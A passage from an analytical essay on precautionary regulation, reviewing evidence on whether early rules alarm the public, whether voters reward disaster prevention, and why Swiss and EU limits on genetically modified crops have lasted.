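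Lawmakers passed the Vermont law in the spring of 2014, more than two years before it took effect. If the decision alarmed people, the "before" figures would already include that alarm, and the later drop in opposition would overstate how much the law calmed people. Vermonters' opposition did rise between March 2014 and March 2016, while concern elsewhere barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of seeing labels in shops than about the effect of learning that a government has made a rule.

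### Why the findings conflict

The difference may depend on who acts. Authorities set stricter limits on masts, against a danger nobody can see. Advice on phone calls lets people take precautions themselves, and so does a label, even though the law behind it binds food companies. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues argue that people who feel in control worry less, and their participants did feel more in control after reading the tips. This would explain both the calm in Vermont and why the early experiments, which mostly described action by authorities, found more worry than the recent ones.

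But the recent experiments also used the term "electromagnetic fields" instead of "electrosmog", recruited from the general public instead of universities, and took place some twenty years after the early ones, when people were more used to mobile phones. Any of these changes could have reduced worry. Randomly assigning people to read about either a binding limit or personal advice on the same risk would settle the matter, but no one has done this yet.

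The use of students is a less convincing explanation. It fits the Australian result, but the experiments in Germany and Greece used broad samples and still found some increases in worry.

Repeated exposure may also matter, since participants in an experiment read a text once, while shoppers in Vermont saw labels week after week. A warning may alarm people at first and then become ordinary, particularly on products they already like. Lusk has suggested that shoppers who saw the label on a trusted brand concluded that the ingredients must be acceptable. However, the gap between Vermont and the rest of the country grew again between November 2016 and March 2017, when it should have kept shrinking if familiarity calmed people.

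Cousin and Siegrist (2011), in *Cell Phones and Health Concerns*, gave 408 Swiss citizens booklets about mobile phones and found that their concern about phones was still higher two weeks later. The increase was similar whether or not the booklet contained precautionary advice, so it seems to have come simply from reading about the subject. Some of the apparent alarm at a precautionary rule may therefore be a reaction to the publicity that comes with it.

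On balance, learning about a precaution probably makes people slightly more worried, especially if others impose it and people can do nothing themselves. There is no good evidence that it makes them less worried. But the experiments tested a rather narrow set of precautions. None tested a ban on a whole technology, like the European and Swiss restrictions on genetically modified crops, or a rule that enlists the public to watch for the danger, as Florida does by collecting reports of suspected spraying from aircraft. Either could signal danger much more strongly than a tip about phone calls.

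### Trust hardly changes

There is little evidence that precautions raise trust, and so little evidence that they calm people that way. Trust fell in the smallest experiment, with 84 people, and did not change significantly in the Swiss experiment or the largest one. The only hint of an increase came from Greece in the 2025 study, and only after the researchers adjusted for how relevant people found the topic. Vermont's surveys did not ask about trust in government.

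In the 2026 experiment, people who trusted the radiation authorities more were less worried, but reading about a precaution did little to change that trust. On a seven-point scale, average trust differed by less than 0.1 between the three texts, and by about 0.5 between Germans and Greeks. Trust in an authority seems to depend much more on people's long experience of their institutions than on one announcement.

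The experiments may also understate how much a rule can increase trust. In the two 5G studies, the researchers attributed the information to a fictional agency so that people's opinions of real ones would not affect the results. That made sense for comparing texts, but a fictional agency has no record, and a short survey can't measure the trust a regulator might earn over years.

None of these experiments measured public legitimacy. Someone who feels more threatened after reading about Switzerland's limits could easily conclude that the Swiss government was right to impose them. So even if precautions cause some worry, they could either raise or lower public legitimacy.

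## Do voters reward governments for harm that never happens?

A precaution may worry people slightly when they first hear of it, but the government that adopted it then has to defend it through years in which nothing happens. Suppose a technology has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster during one government's term, and the government passes a rule that is certain to prevent it. In 19 cases out of 20, there would have been no disaster anyway, so the rule restricts people without preventing anything. In the twentieth case the rule prevents a disaster, but voters cannot tell that case from the other 19 unless they learn of the danger some other way, such as from a near miss or a disaster in a country without the rule.

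Such a rule can still be worth the money. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a 5 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $5 billion, so a rule that costs $2 billion is good value. But 19 in 20 governments that adopt such a rule will have spent the money and prevented nothing. If the risk stays at 5 percent per term, it takes 14 four-year terms, or 56 years, before the rule is more likely than not to have prevented a disaster.

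Even a careful voter learns nothing about a government from a term in which no disaster happens. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) argue that rational voters who never blame a government for bad luck may still change their vote after a disaster, because they have learned something about the people in charge. A government that prevents the disaster loses that chance to show its ability. In *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, Fox and Van Weelden model a policymaker who wants to keep the job and whose actions the public cannot observe. If a crisis is rare enough, this policymaker does not try to prevent it, even when it could be catastrophic and prevention would serve the public.

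### What carries over from floods and storms

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on natural disasters, because governments spend money both before and after them and voters can then respond. Flood defences resemble early regulation in that the costs come first, the benefits come later if at all, and nobody sees the damage that did not occur.

Voters should find it easier to thank a government for a levee than for an early rule on a new technology. Floods have already done harm, so few people doubt the danger, whereas many may doubt a speculative one. Flood defences also cost each taxpayer little and take no product off the market. On the other hand, people are more likely to notice a ban on something they use than a levee in the next county.

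These studies also measure votes or support, not legitimacy. A voter who gives the government no credit for a levee can still accept its right to build one.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. For each county, they added up federal spending over the previous three years on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They examined whether the president's party did better where spending had risen. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, so a county's lasting loyalty to one party cannot produce the result.

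Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending was not associated with a gain. The estimate was slightly negative, and its margin of error allows for a reward at most about 15 percent as large as the one for relief.

Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Since individuals received just 0.4 percent of preparedness spending, the study cannot show whether voters ignore prevention in particular or shared benefits in general. An early rule would be at a disadvantage in either case, because it aims to prevent harm and does not pay individuals.

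Yet the preparedness money seems to have been well spent. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent rise in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced later damage by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before an election, so the extra spending saved about $49 million in that period, or $7.37 per dollar. Because flood defences last longer than three years, the total saving comes to about $15 per dollar, after allowing for wear and for what the money could have earned elsewhere. These figures are rough. The margin of error on the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13, and the next project a government chooses may be less useful than the average past one.

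Federal spending shifted from preparedness toward relief, the direction that voters' choices encouraged. Before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 1 cent, or 5 cents including grants to fire departments, which were mostly a response to terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. This is not a matter of remembering only the last few months, since relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president to thank does not explain the result.

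The study has two weaknesses. Presidents tend to send more relief to counties that already support them, and although the model adjusts for past votes, relief was not assigned at random. Preparedness spending was also small, at between 53 cents and $1.59 per person in each three-year period, excluding fire grants, so voters may have ignored it because it was too small to notice.

Evidence from other countries points roughly the same way. In *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, Morvan and Paty (2023) found that disasters reduced French mayors' chances of re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans protected town budgets from the cost of disasters, but voters did not reward mayors for the plans. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) summarises a study by Cavalcanti of droughts in Brazil. Voters there gave the president's party some credit for preparedness,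 but the reward for relief was larger and more certain.

### Why a sensible voter might distrust prevention

Voters may fail to reward prevention even if they are not short-sighted. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which fully rational voters re-elect politicians who spend too little on prevention and would punish any who spent more.

In the model, politicians know how likely a disaster is and whether they themselves are honest or corrupt. Voters know neither, but they see how much the government spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens and how much relief follows. Corrupt politicians can profit from prevention spending, for instance by steering contracts to friends, so they favour it even when there is little danger.

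Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 politicians are corrupt and that the danger is serious enough to justify prevention in one term out of ten. The 20 corrupt politicians always spend on prevention. The 80 honest ones spend only when the danger justifies it, so on average 8 of them do. About 71 percent of those who spend (20 of 28) are therefore corrupt. A voter who sees prevention spending and knows nothing else should prefer a challenger, who has only a 20 percent chance of being corrupt.

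An honest politician who knows that a serious danger is coming has to choose between protecting the public and keeping the job, and may well choose the job. If corrupt politicians also want to stay in office, they hold back on prevention as well. Spending on prevention then falls below what voters would want if they knew the danger. Voters realise this but have no reason to vote out an incumbent who looks like all the others. Promising to reward prevention would not help, because by election day the money is already spent and voters are choosing who should govern next.

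The argument also applies to early rules if officials can gain from exaggerating a danger. An agency may gain staff and powers, and an established firm may gain protection from newer competitors. Many respondents in the Maryland survey on testing AI programs found a similar argument about federal bureaucrats convincing. The suspicion that officials exaggerate dangers for their own gain bears more directly on legitimacy than the other explanations for weak rewards do.

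A laboratory experiment by Talbot Andrews and colleagues supports part of the model. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes how thirty students in groups of five used real money to prevent simulated disasters. Leaders knew what prevention cost and could exaggerate it to the other players. When leaders stood to gain from exaggerating, the others trusted them less and contributed less. Andrews suggests committing funds to specific plans in advance, so that voters can see where the money will go. For a regulator, the equivalent might be narrow powers that it cannot easily turn to other uses.

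Hartmann found a different reason for distrust in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. In six rounds of a face-to-face survey, people chose between two invented candidates for parliament after a flood. The candidates' prevention and relief efforts, and the information about whether those efforts had worked, varied at random. Respondents gave more credit for relief than for prevention, but when they learned that prevention had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. They seem to expect prevention to fail, and Hartmann found no evidence that corruption explains this expectation. Respondents who repeatedly saw prevention succeed became more willing to reward it.

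A third obstacle is the expected cost of prevention. Andrews and Ryan (2022), in *Preferences for Prevention*, found that people assume expensive problems have expensive solutions. Someone who hears that a technology could cause a catastrophe may therefore expect the rule to be expensive even when it is cheap.

### Surveys in which voters prefer prevention

All these explanations assume that voters do little to reward prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the usual inference that voters therefore do not want it. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, using quotas to match the population rather than random samples. In 2021 they explained the difference between prevention and relief, warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, and asked which the government should put first. Sixty-nine percent chose prevention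 and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

Gilens and colleagues tried to check whether people had simply picked the answer that sounded wiser. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents what came to mind about spending on disasters, and 30 percent brought up prevention while 33 percent brought up relief. Reading arguments for relief lowered support for putting prevention first only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for prevention and 0.72 among those who had also read arguments for relief.

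They then tested whether these opinions affected votes. Respondents rated an invented governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, or declined to do so. Increasing prevention spending raised the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. Each person rated all four versions, which may have encouraged comparisons, but the result was similar when the researchers used only the first version each person saw.

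Real votes provide some support. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had put eleven of them to voters at general elections, and voters passed nine of those (82 percent). The pass rate for all such proposals in a similar period was 75 percent, which would have meant about eight of the eleven. So prevention is not unusually unpopular with voters, but eleven votes are too few to show much more.

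One of the measures, California's Proposition 1E of 2006, also appears in Healy and Malhotra's study, as evidence for nearly the opposite view. It raised $4.1 billion for flood control and passed with 64 percent of the vote. In January 2005 experts had called the flood danger in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and supporters cited Katrina in the argument printed for voters. Californians were willing to pay for prevention, but they voted after seeing the harm happen somewhere else. Supporters of a rule against a speculative harm have no such example to cite.

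*Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. Gilens and colleagues point out that the median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3 percent of the combined spending.

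Bechtel and Mannino also asked how people would vote on a dam that would cut the damage from each flood by $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. They set the price at random at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. The dam would save an average of $2 million a year, so even the most expensive version would pay for itself in seven years. More than 60 percent supported a dam. Better information about costs and effectiveness changed support by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference, but patient people were more willing to invest.

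Bechtel and Mannino tried to explain why voters might oppose preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues read the same answers as evidence that voters support it. Gilens and colleagues' reading fits the figures better, but that support may not last. Between 2021 and 2023, as the pandemic receded, average support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3 points for relief.

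### What politicians believe about their voters

Elected officials provide little prevention, which is puzzling if voters want it. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the American public and state legislators and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. But legislators typically assume that voters care more about help after a disaster, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study. Legislators responded to what they thought voters wanted, but they remained more willing to spend on relief.

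Gilens and colleagues report that respondents, after learning what their state spent on preparedness and relief, wanted about six times as much for both. This is weaker evidence than the choice between the two, because respondents could ask for more of both without giving anything up.

Legislators misjudge what voters say they want, but Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that they correctly judge what wins votes. That judgement can be self-fulfilling. Officials who expect no reward for prevention have little reason to publicise it, so voters hear little about it and don't reward it.

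### Wanting prevention without hearing of it

The findings conflict less once one considers what voters knew in each case.

| Evidence | What voters knew about the prevention | Reward for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections, 1988–2004 | Whatever they had noticed | None found |
| French mayors, 2008–2020 | Whatever they had noticed | None found |
| Brazilian elections after droughts | Whatever they had noticed | Some, but less than for relief |
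| Invented candidates in Malawi | The effort made, and whether it worked | Similar to relief when it worked |
| Invented American governors | The decision and its cost | About three times that for relief |
| American ballot measures | The proposal on the ballot | Passed about as often as other measures |

Voters mostly reward prevention when someone tells them about it and overlook it otherwise. But this could explain the whole gap between survey and election results only if almost no one heard about prevention. Suppose that people who hear about a new flood wall become ten points more likely to vote for the incumbent. If one voter in a hundred hears about it, the incumbent gains a tenth of a point, which Healy and Malhotra's method could not detect. If one in five hears about it, the gain is two points, more than twice what they found for a large increase in relief. So either hardly anyone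 hears about prevention, or people reward it more generously in a survey than in a real election, where it competes with everything else they care about, and probably both are true.

One American programme provides weak evidence that publicity can help governments win votes for disaster prevention. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. But the agency had chosen the communities, so other differences between the counties may explain the difference in votes. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound region. People there later credited the programme with limiting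 the damage.

Public attention can also push governments towards too much prevention. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security after September 11 may be an example, since every passenger sees it. But attention fades with time. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to account for the drop.

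Governments also prepare for reasons other than winning votes. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that they prepare where ruling elites are motivated and the state is capable. But a government that wants credit has to tell people about the harm it is preventing.

Governments have a harder time winning credit for an early rule than for a levee. The firms and users that a rule restricts learn of it immediately, while the people it protects may never know they were at risk. Short, one of the researchers behind the 2021 and 2023 surveys, thinks a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it is meant to avoid (Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*). But explaining the possible losses from a new technology means describing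 a danger many people had not considered, and the experiments on mobile phones suggest this could make some of them more worried.

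## Why have limits on genetically modified crops lasted so long?

Voters seldom thank a government for preventing harm, yet European limits on genetically modified (GM) crops have lasted for more than 25 years, and Swiss voters imposed one themselves. GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species so that the plant resists insects or survives a weedkiller. Farmers in North and South America have grown them on a large scale since the mid-1990s. The harm to health that many Europeans fear is still speculative. Some environmental worries are better supported, since weeds in the Americas have evolved resistance to the weedkiller farmers spray on many of these crops.

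### Early rules that did not reassure

Europe regulated GM organisms early, and by 1990 companies needed official authorisation to test one in a field or put it on the market. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) recounts that the European Commission and the industry hoped these rules, which followed the precautionary principle, would also prevent public opposition.

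That hope failed when the first cargoes of GM soya and maize arrived from the United States in 1996 and a public controversy broke out. The EU authorised no new GM products after April 1998, and its environment ministers established a de facto moratorium in June 1999. Large supermarket chains promised to keep GM ingredients out of at least their own brands, and food manufacturers changed their recipes.

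The EU resumed approvals in 2004, after adopting stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Almost all of them have been for imports. European farmers grow a single GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015, EU law has let each member state ban cultivation on its territory, and more than half have done so.

The EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops was probably popular, but its legal basis was weak. EU law required officials to decide on each application, and ministers stopped deciding. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the halt had caused undue delay. Someone could welcome the result and still doubt that ministers had the right to reach it this way.

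### What people objected to

Marris and colleagues tried to find out why the 1990 rules had not satisfied people. Between September 1998 and October 1999, they held 55 focus groups (guided discussions among small groups of ordinary citizens) in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They recruited groups they expected to disagree, and were surprised to hear much the same arguments in every country and every group. The arguments also stayed the same over the year, although public debate became much more intense in Britain and France.

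Most participants were ambivalent about GM crops. They wanted to know why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and why nobody had told them before the products reached their food. They also asked whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies, and who would answer for any unforeseen harm. An authorisation procedure addresses only some of these concerns, since it can establish whether a particular maize is safe enough to sell but not whether anyone needs it.

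Participants knew little about genetics or the rules, and an early rule cannot reassure people who have never heard of it. They did know how institutions had behaved in the past. Many brought up BSE, or mad cow disease, which British officials had played down for years before acknowledging in 1996 that it had probably killed people. Policymakers tended to treat BSE as an unlucky exception that had damaged trust, but participants saw the handling of it as normal official behaviour and expected more of the same with GM crops. They also assumed that well-meant rules would not be fully applied.

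They assumed that science could not foresee every effect of a new technology, and they did not demand zero risk. They distrusted officials who denied this uncertainty. If this is right, a government that adopts an early rule and then insists there is nothing to worry about may lose more trust than one that admits the uncertainty.

Focus groups bring out people's reasons well but cannot show how common each reason is. People may also give more thoughtful reasons in a long discussion than the ones that guide them in a shop. All the groups met after the cargoes had arrived, so they cannot show what Europeans thought of the rules in 1990.

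*Biotechnology and the European public* reports that the November 1999 round of the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found Europeans increasingly opposed to GM food but still supportive of medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. The 2005 round again found general opposition to GM crops in all but a few countries, and widespread support for medical and industrial biotechnology. Resistance to GM food was an exception among the technologies in that survey, so a general fear of science does not explain it.

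Researchers disagree about why medical uses of genetic modification met less opposition. *Biotechnology and the European public* argues that people reject a new technology's risks when they see no real benefit or a genuine moral difficulty. Marris and colleagues found that personal benefit was not the main reason. Their focus group participants thought that medicines were better tested, came with better information and left people more choice. The explanations overlap, since one of the groups' main questions was "Why do we need this?" If only benefits matter, opposition should fade once companies sell something shoppers want, whatever regulators do, but if testing, information and choice also matter, a useful crop could still meet resistance.

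### The Swiss votes

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has come closest to asking a whole country whether it wants a rule made before harm appears. Swiss citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote, a process called a popular initiative. The amendment passes only if most voters and most cantons, the Swiss states, approve it.

The first vote, in 1998, was on a proposal to ban genetically altered animals and field trials of GM plants, and to end patents on such animals and plants. Voters rejected it by two to one, and every canton voted no. Times Higher Education reported that scientists had feared it would drive biomedical research abroad.

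Seven years later, environmental, consumer and farming groups proposed a much narrower measure, a five-year ban on GM organisms in agriculture. The government and parliament recommended a no vote, arguing that a 2003 law allowing GM crops under certain conditions was safe enough and that a ban could harm research. The campaigners replied that they did not oppose research and wanted more time to consider the risks. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss back GM moratorium and Sunday shopping*, 55.7 percent of voters and all 26 cantons approved the ban. The initiative was only the 15th to pass in modern Swiss history.

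| Year | Proposal | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Ban on GM animals, field trials and related patents | Voters | Rejected by two to one |
| 2005 | Five-year ban on GM plants and animals in farming | Voters | Passed with 55.7 percent |
| 2010 to 2017 | Three extensions, the last to the end of 2021 | Parliament | Passed |
| 2021 | Extension to the end of 2025, with no exemption for gene editing | Parliament | Passed; lower house rejected an exemption by 144 to 27 |
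| 2025 | Extension to the end of 2030 | Parliament | Passed; no votes against in the upper house |

Support for restrictions among Swiss voters rose from about 33 percent in 1998 to 55.7 percent in 2005, but this does not show that the Swiss had turned against biotechnology. The 1998 proposal threatened medical research, which Europeans generally supported, while the 2005 one left laboratories and field trials alone and was due to expire. Years of controversy in the EU between the votes may also have changed opinions, and two votes cannot separate these causes. Still, a small majority of voters accepted a limited, temporary precaution after a large majority had rejected a sweeping one.

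The losing side's reaction is better evidence of legitimacy than the size of the majority. The economics minister, Joseph Deiss, whose government had opposed the initiative, accepted the result, and the ban took effect the next day. Times Higher Education (2005) reported that EuropaBio, the European biotechnology industry's association, regretted the result and warned that investment in research would suffer, noting that field trials in the EU had declined significantly during the halt on approvals. But EuropaBio did not dispute the voters' right to make the decision.

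Turnout was 42 percent, so about 23 percent of the electorate voted for the ban. Such turnout is normal in Switzerland, where most people regard the results as binding whether or not they voted.

### A five-year ban that will last 25 years

Switzerland's ban on GM crops will have lasted 25 years by the end of 2030. The country did carry out the review that precautionary rules are supposed to include. The government commissioned a national research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants, and parliament extended the ban in 2010 partly to wait for the results. In 2012 the researchers reported finding no harm to health or the environment from genetic engineering as such, although they expected only modest economic gains for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the ban again despite the findings on safety.

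That decision is hard to defend if the ban was only a way to gain time for research, but the 2005 campaigners had also argued that it would help farmers market organic products. Legislators had no strong reason to reopen the question, since safety was less in doubt and there was little money to be made from the crops.

More recently, parliament has been waiting for a new law on gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen point and need not add a gene from another species. Gene editing was not a practical option for crop breeders in 2005. Parliament asked the government to propose rules, but the government was slow to do so. The business federation economiesuisse complains that the ban therefore still covers methods that could produce crops needing less pesticide. In 2024 a committee of the lower house proposed extending the ban to the end of 2027 because parliament would not have time to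 pass the new law before the ban expired. The government, which had told voters twenty years earlier that the country did not need a ban, then asked for a five-year extension. Swissinfo reports that the upper house agreed with two abstentions and no votes against.

In the best-known recent poll, published in September 2021, 79 percent of respondents supported extending the Swiss ban and 73 percent rejected GM crops. The sponsor, swiss-food.ch, is a platform financed by the agricultural companies Syngenta and Bayer, which would have preferred less opposition to GM crops. The figures come from *Switzerland extends moratorium*, published by VLOG, a German trade association for food made without genetic engineering, which has an interest in publicizing them.

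The sponsors preferred another result from the same poll. Almost half the respondents did not understand the term "genome editing", so the pollsters explained it, and two-thirds then considered the new methods useful for agriculture. Approval was highest for specific products, such as apples that resist fire blight, a bacterial disease. The Swiss alliance against GM farming objected that the explanation left out possible risks and that none of these "miracle plants" was nearly ready for sale. The objection is fair, but asking about "genetic engineering" in general is not neutral either, because it invites people to think of the products they like least. Many Swiss apparently support the ban and would also welcome some of the plants it keeps out. They are less attached to the ban when they hear about a particular crop, much as Americans in the AI polls supported regulation in general more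 readily than a particular rule.

### Imported feed and irradiated seeds

Critics say the restrictions make little sense as protection against danger. Switzerland bans growing GM crops but not selling them as food or animal feed, and it has authorised one GM soya and three GM maize varieties for those uses, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's page *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The ban on growing does not protect consumers if the crops are dangerous to eat, and it is hard to justify if they are safe.

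The split goes back to the text that voters approved, set out in the Bundesversammlung's *Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2005). It banned GM plants and seed that could reproduce and were meant for use in the environment, along with GM animals for food production. This has some logic, because pollen and seed from a GM field can reach a neighbour who wants to farm without them, whereas soya fed to a cow does not spread. One focus-group participant made the same point by remarking that bees fly from field to field. Grain can still spill from lorries, a risk the committee examined, but a spill is much smaller than a field.

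On this view the ban protects other people's choices more than their health. The argument works better in Switzerland than in the EU. Swiss feed buyers have voluntarily avoided GM imports almost entirely since the late 2000s. EU livestock eat a lot of GM soya, and shops do not have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs. EU shoppers who want to avoid GM farming altogether must rely on private labels, such as the one VLOG promotes.

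Mutation breeding is a harder case for defenders of the limits. Since the middle of the twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and kept the useful plants. EU and Swiss law exempt these plants from the rules on GM organisms. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record, which put gene editing under the full GM rules. The ruling meant that even a plant with one deliberate change needed a risk assessment and a label, although neither was required for mutation-bred plants with many unknown changes.

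Treating an old method leniently because of its long safety record is defensible and fits the precautionary principle. It is less consistent with the argument for consumer choice, because shoppers who dislike mutation breeding have no label to help them avoid it. Marris and colleagues add that people who called GM crops unnatural did not necessarily believe that other modern breeding was natural. Most of them had probably never heard of irradiated seeds, so it is unclear whether the inconsistency bothers anyone except scientists and breeders.

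Some people defend the limits without appealing to risk. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei's *Die Schweiz kann anders!* (roughly, "Switzerland can do things differently", 2026), an issue of the Swiss alliance's magazine, presents farming without genetic engineering as something to hand on to future generations. VLOG's director, Alexander Hissting, said in 2021: "Genetic engineering and Swiss alp cheese simply do not fit." Research cannot refute this view, because it is not a claim about danger. It can still be a legitimate reason for a rule if voters share it, but campaigners gave a different reason when they asked for five years to study the risks.

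### The EU loosens its rules

In June 2026 the EU removed much of the inconsistency over breeding methods. Its new law covers plants from "new genomic techniques", chiefly gene editing, and regulates them by the genetic result more than by the method. European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding, and the law treats them like conventional plants once officials have verified this. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the existing GM rules, which require risk assessment and authorisation. The law will apply two years after it enters into force, so not before the summer of 2028, and it does not ease the rules for the older kind of GM crop.

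Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't qualify as NGT-1. This creates a new inconsistency, because European farmers already grow herbicide-tolerant crops made by mutation breeding without any GM rules. But it addresses a common objection to the first generation of GM crops, which mostly had these two traits and seemed to offer shoppers nothing.

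The loss of labels is more likely to cause trouble. In a January 2026 letter to members of the European Parliament, the German small farmers' association AbL (2026) protested that consumers could no longer decide for themselves how to eat, and that the law went against Parliament's own vote for labelling in February 2024. After the final vote, a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 organisations from the farming and food industries welcomed the law after more than eight years of negotiation.

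The participants in the 1998 and 1999 focus groups wanted labels for reasons that a safety assessment does not address. A label would let them boycott a product to send its manufacturer a message, help officials trace any harm, and show that the companies had nothing to hide. In Vermont, opposition fell after labels appeared. If shoppers learn in 2028 that gene-edited food has arrived unlabeled, they could well ask why nobody told them, as they did in the 1990s. They may also not care, since many have had thirty years to get used to the subject.

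### Legitimacy, habit or organised interests?

Habit explains part of why the limits have lasted. Swiss farmers have never grown GM crops commercially, and shoppers do not miss products they have never been sold. A ban that comes before the product turns the usual disadvantage of early rules into an advantage, because people do not see the benefits they are missing. Extending the ban is also the easiest course for a parliament that has not agreed on a replacement. But habit does not explain the 2005 vote, or why the lower house chose by a wide margin in 2021 to keep gene editing under the ban.

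Organised interests matter too. Supporters of the restrictions include organic farmers, who can charge more for food free of genetic engineering, and German food producers, who find cross-border trade simpler because of the Swiss ban. But in 2005 the government, the business community and the main parties of the centre-right and right all campaigned against the ban and lost. In a later industry-funded poll, nearly four in five people favoured keeping it. Campaigners can keep an issue in public debate and shape how people think about it, but they could not easily have produced that majority against such opposition.

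The campaigners' organisation has recently looked fragile. In February 2026 they submitted a new initiative demanding labels, a risk assessment for every genetically engineered organism, protection for GM-free farming and limits on patents. It was partly a response to the government's draft law on new breeding methods. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei's *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025) had accused that draft of undermining precaution and misleading consumers. Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern* reported that the initiative had 137,000 supporters. In June the Federal Chancellery, which checks signatures, declared that the initiative had failed because only about 96,200 signatures were valid, some 3,800 too few.

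The organisers say that confirmations from more than 240 local authorities prove that at least 5,000 more valid signatures existed, and they have filed a criminal complaint over the missing ones, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*. The Chancellery found that several hundred of the lists in the packages belonged to other initiatives, as La Télé's *Initiative pour la protection des aliments échoue* (2026) reports, and the organisers announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. Unless a court revives the initiative, there will be no vote on it. The failure is weak evidence about public opinion, because the number of signatures depends mostly on how well a campaign is run, and people may have felt little urgency about signing while the existing ban had almost five years left.

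There is some evidence that the ban has legitimacy in the stricter sense. The Swiss government opposed the ban but carried it out, and later asked to extend it. Business groups have sought a better law from parliament instead of disputing the ban's authority. Opponents could have forced a national vote on any of the extensions by collecting 50,000 signatures, but none did, although they may have expected to lose. This evidence covers only politicians and lobbies. No poll seems to have asked ordinary Swiss people who want GM crops whether they think the ban deserves to be followed.

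The 2005 vote gave the Swiss ban a stronger claim to obedience than the EU's halt had, but voters approved it for only five years. Parliament has since extended it by a total of twenty years without another popular vote. Most people who could vote on it now did not vote in 2005, because they were too young, were not yet citizens or chose not to.

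## Why did nanotechnology rules cause so little conflict?

Europe's dispute over GM crops shows that early rules can fail to prevent a fight, but they seem to have prevented one over nanotechnology. Nanotechnology means making and using materials between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Substances can gain new properties at that size, which makes them useful in products such as sunscreen, car tyres and food packaging, but also makes their health effects hard to predict.

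The European Union began to regulate nanotechnology while most of its harms were still speculative. Jaspers (2012), in *Not Another GMO*, describes a decade with remarkably few campaigns and little public concern, and attributes much of this to how the EU regulated the technology.

### The fight that people expected

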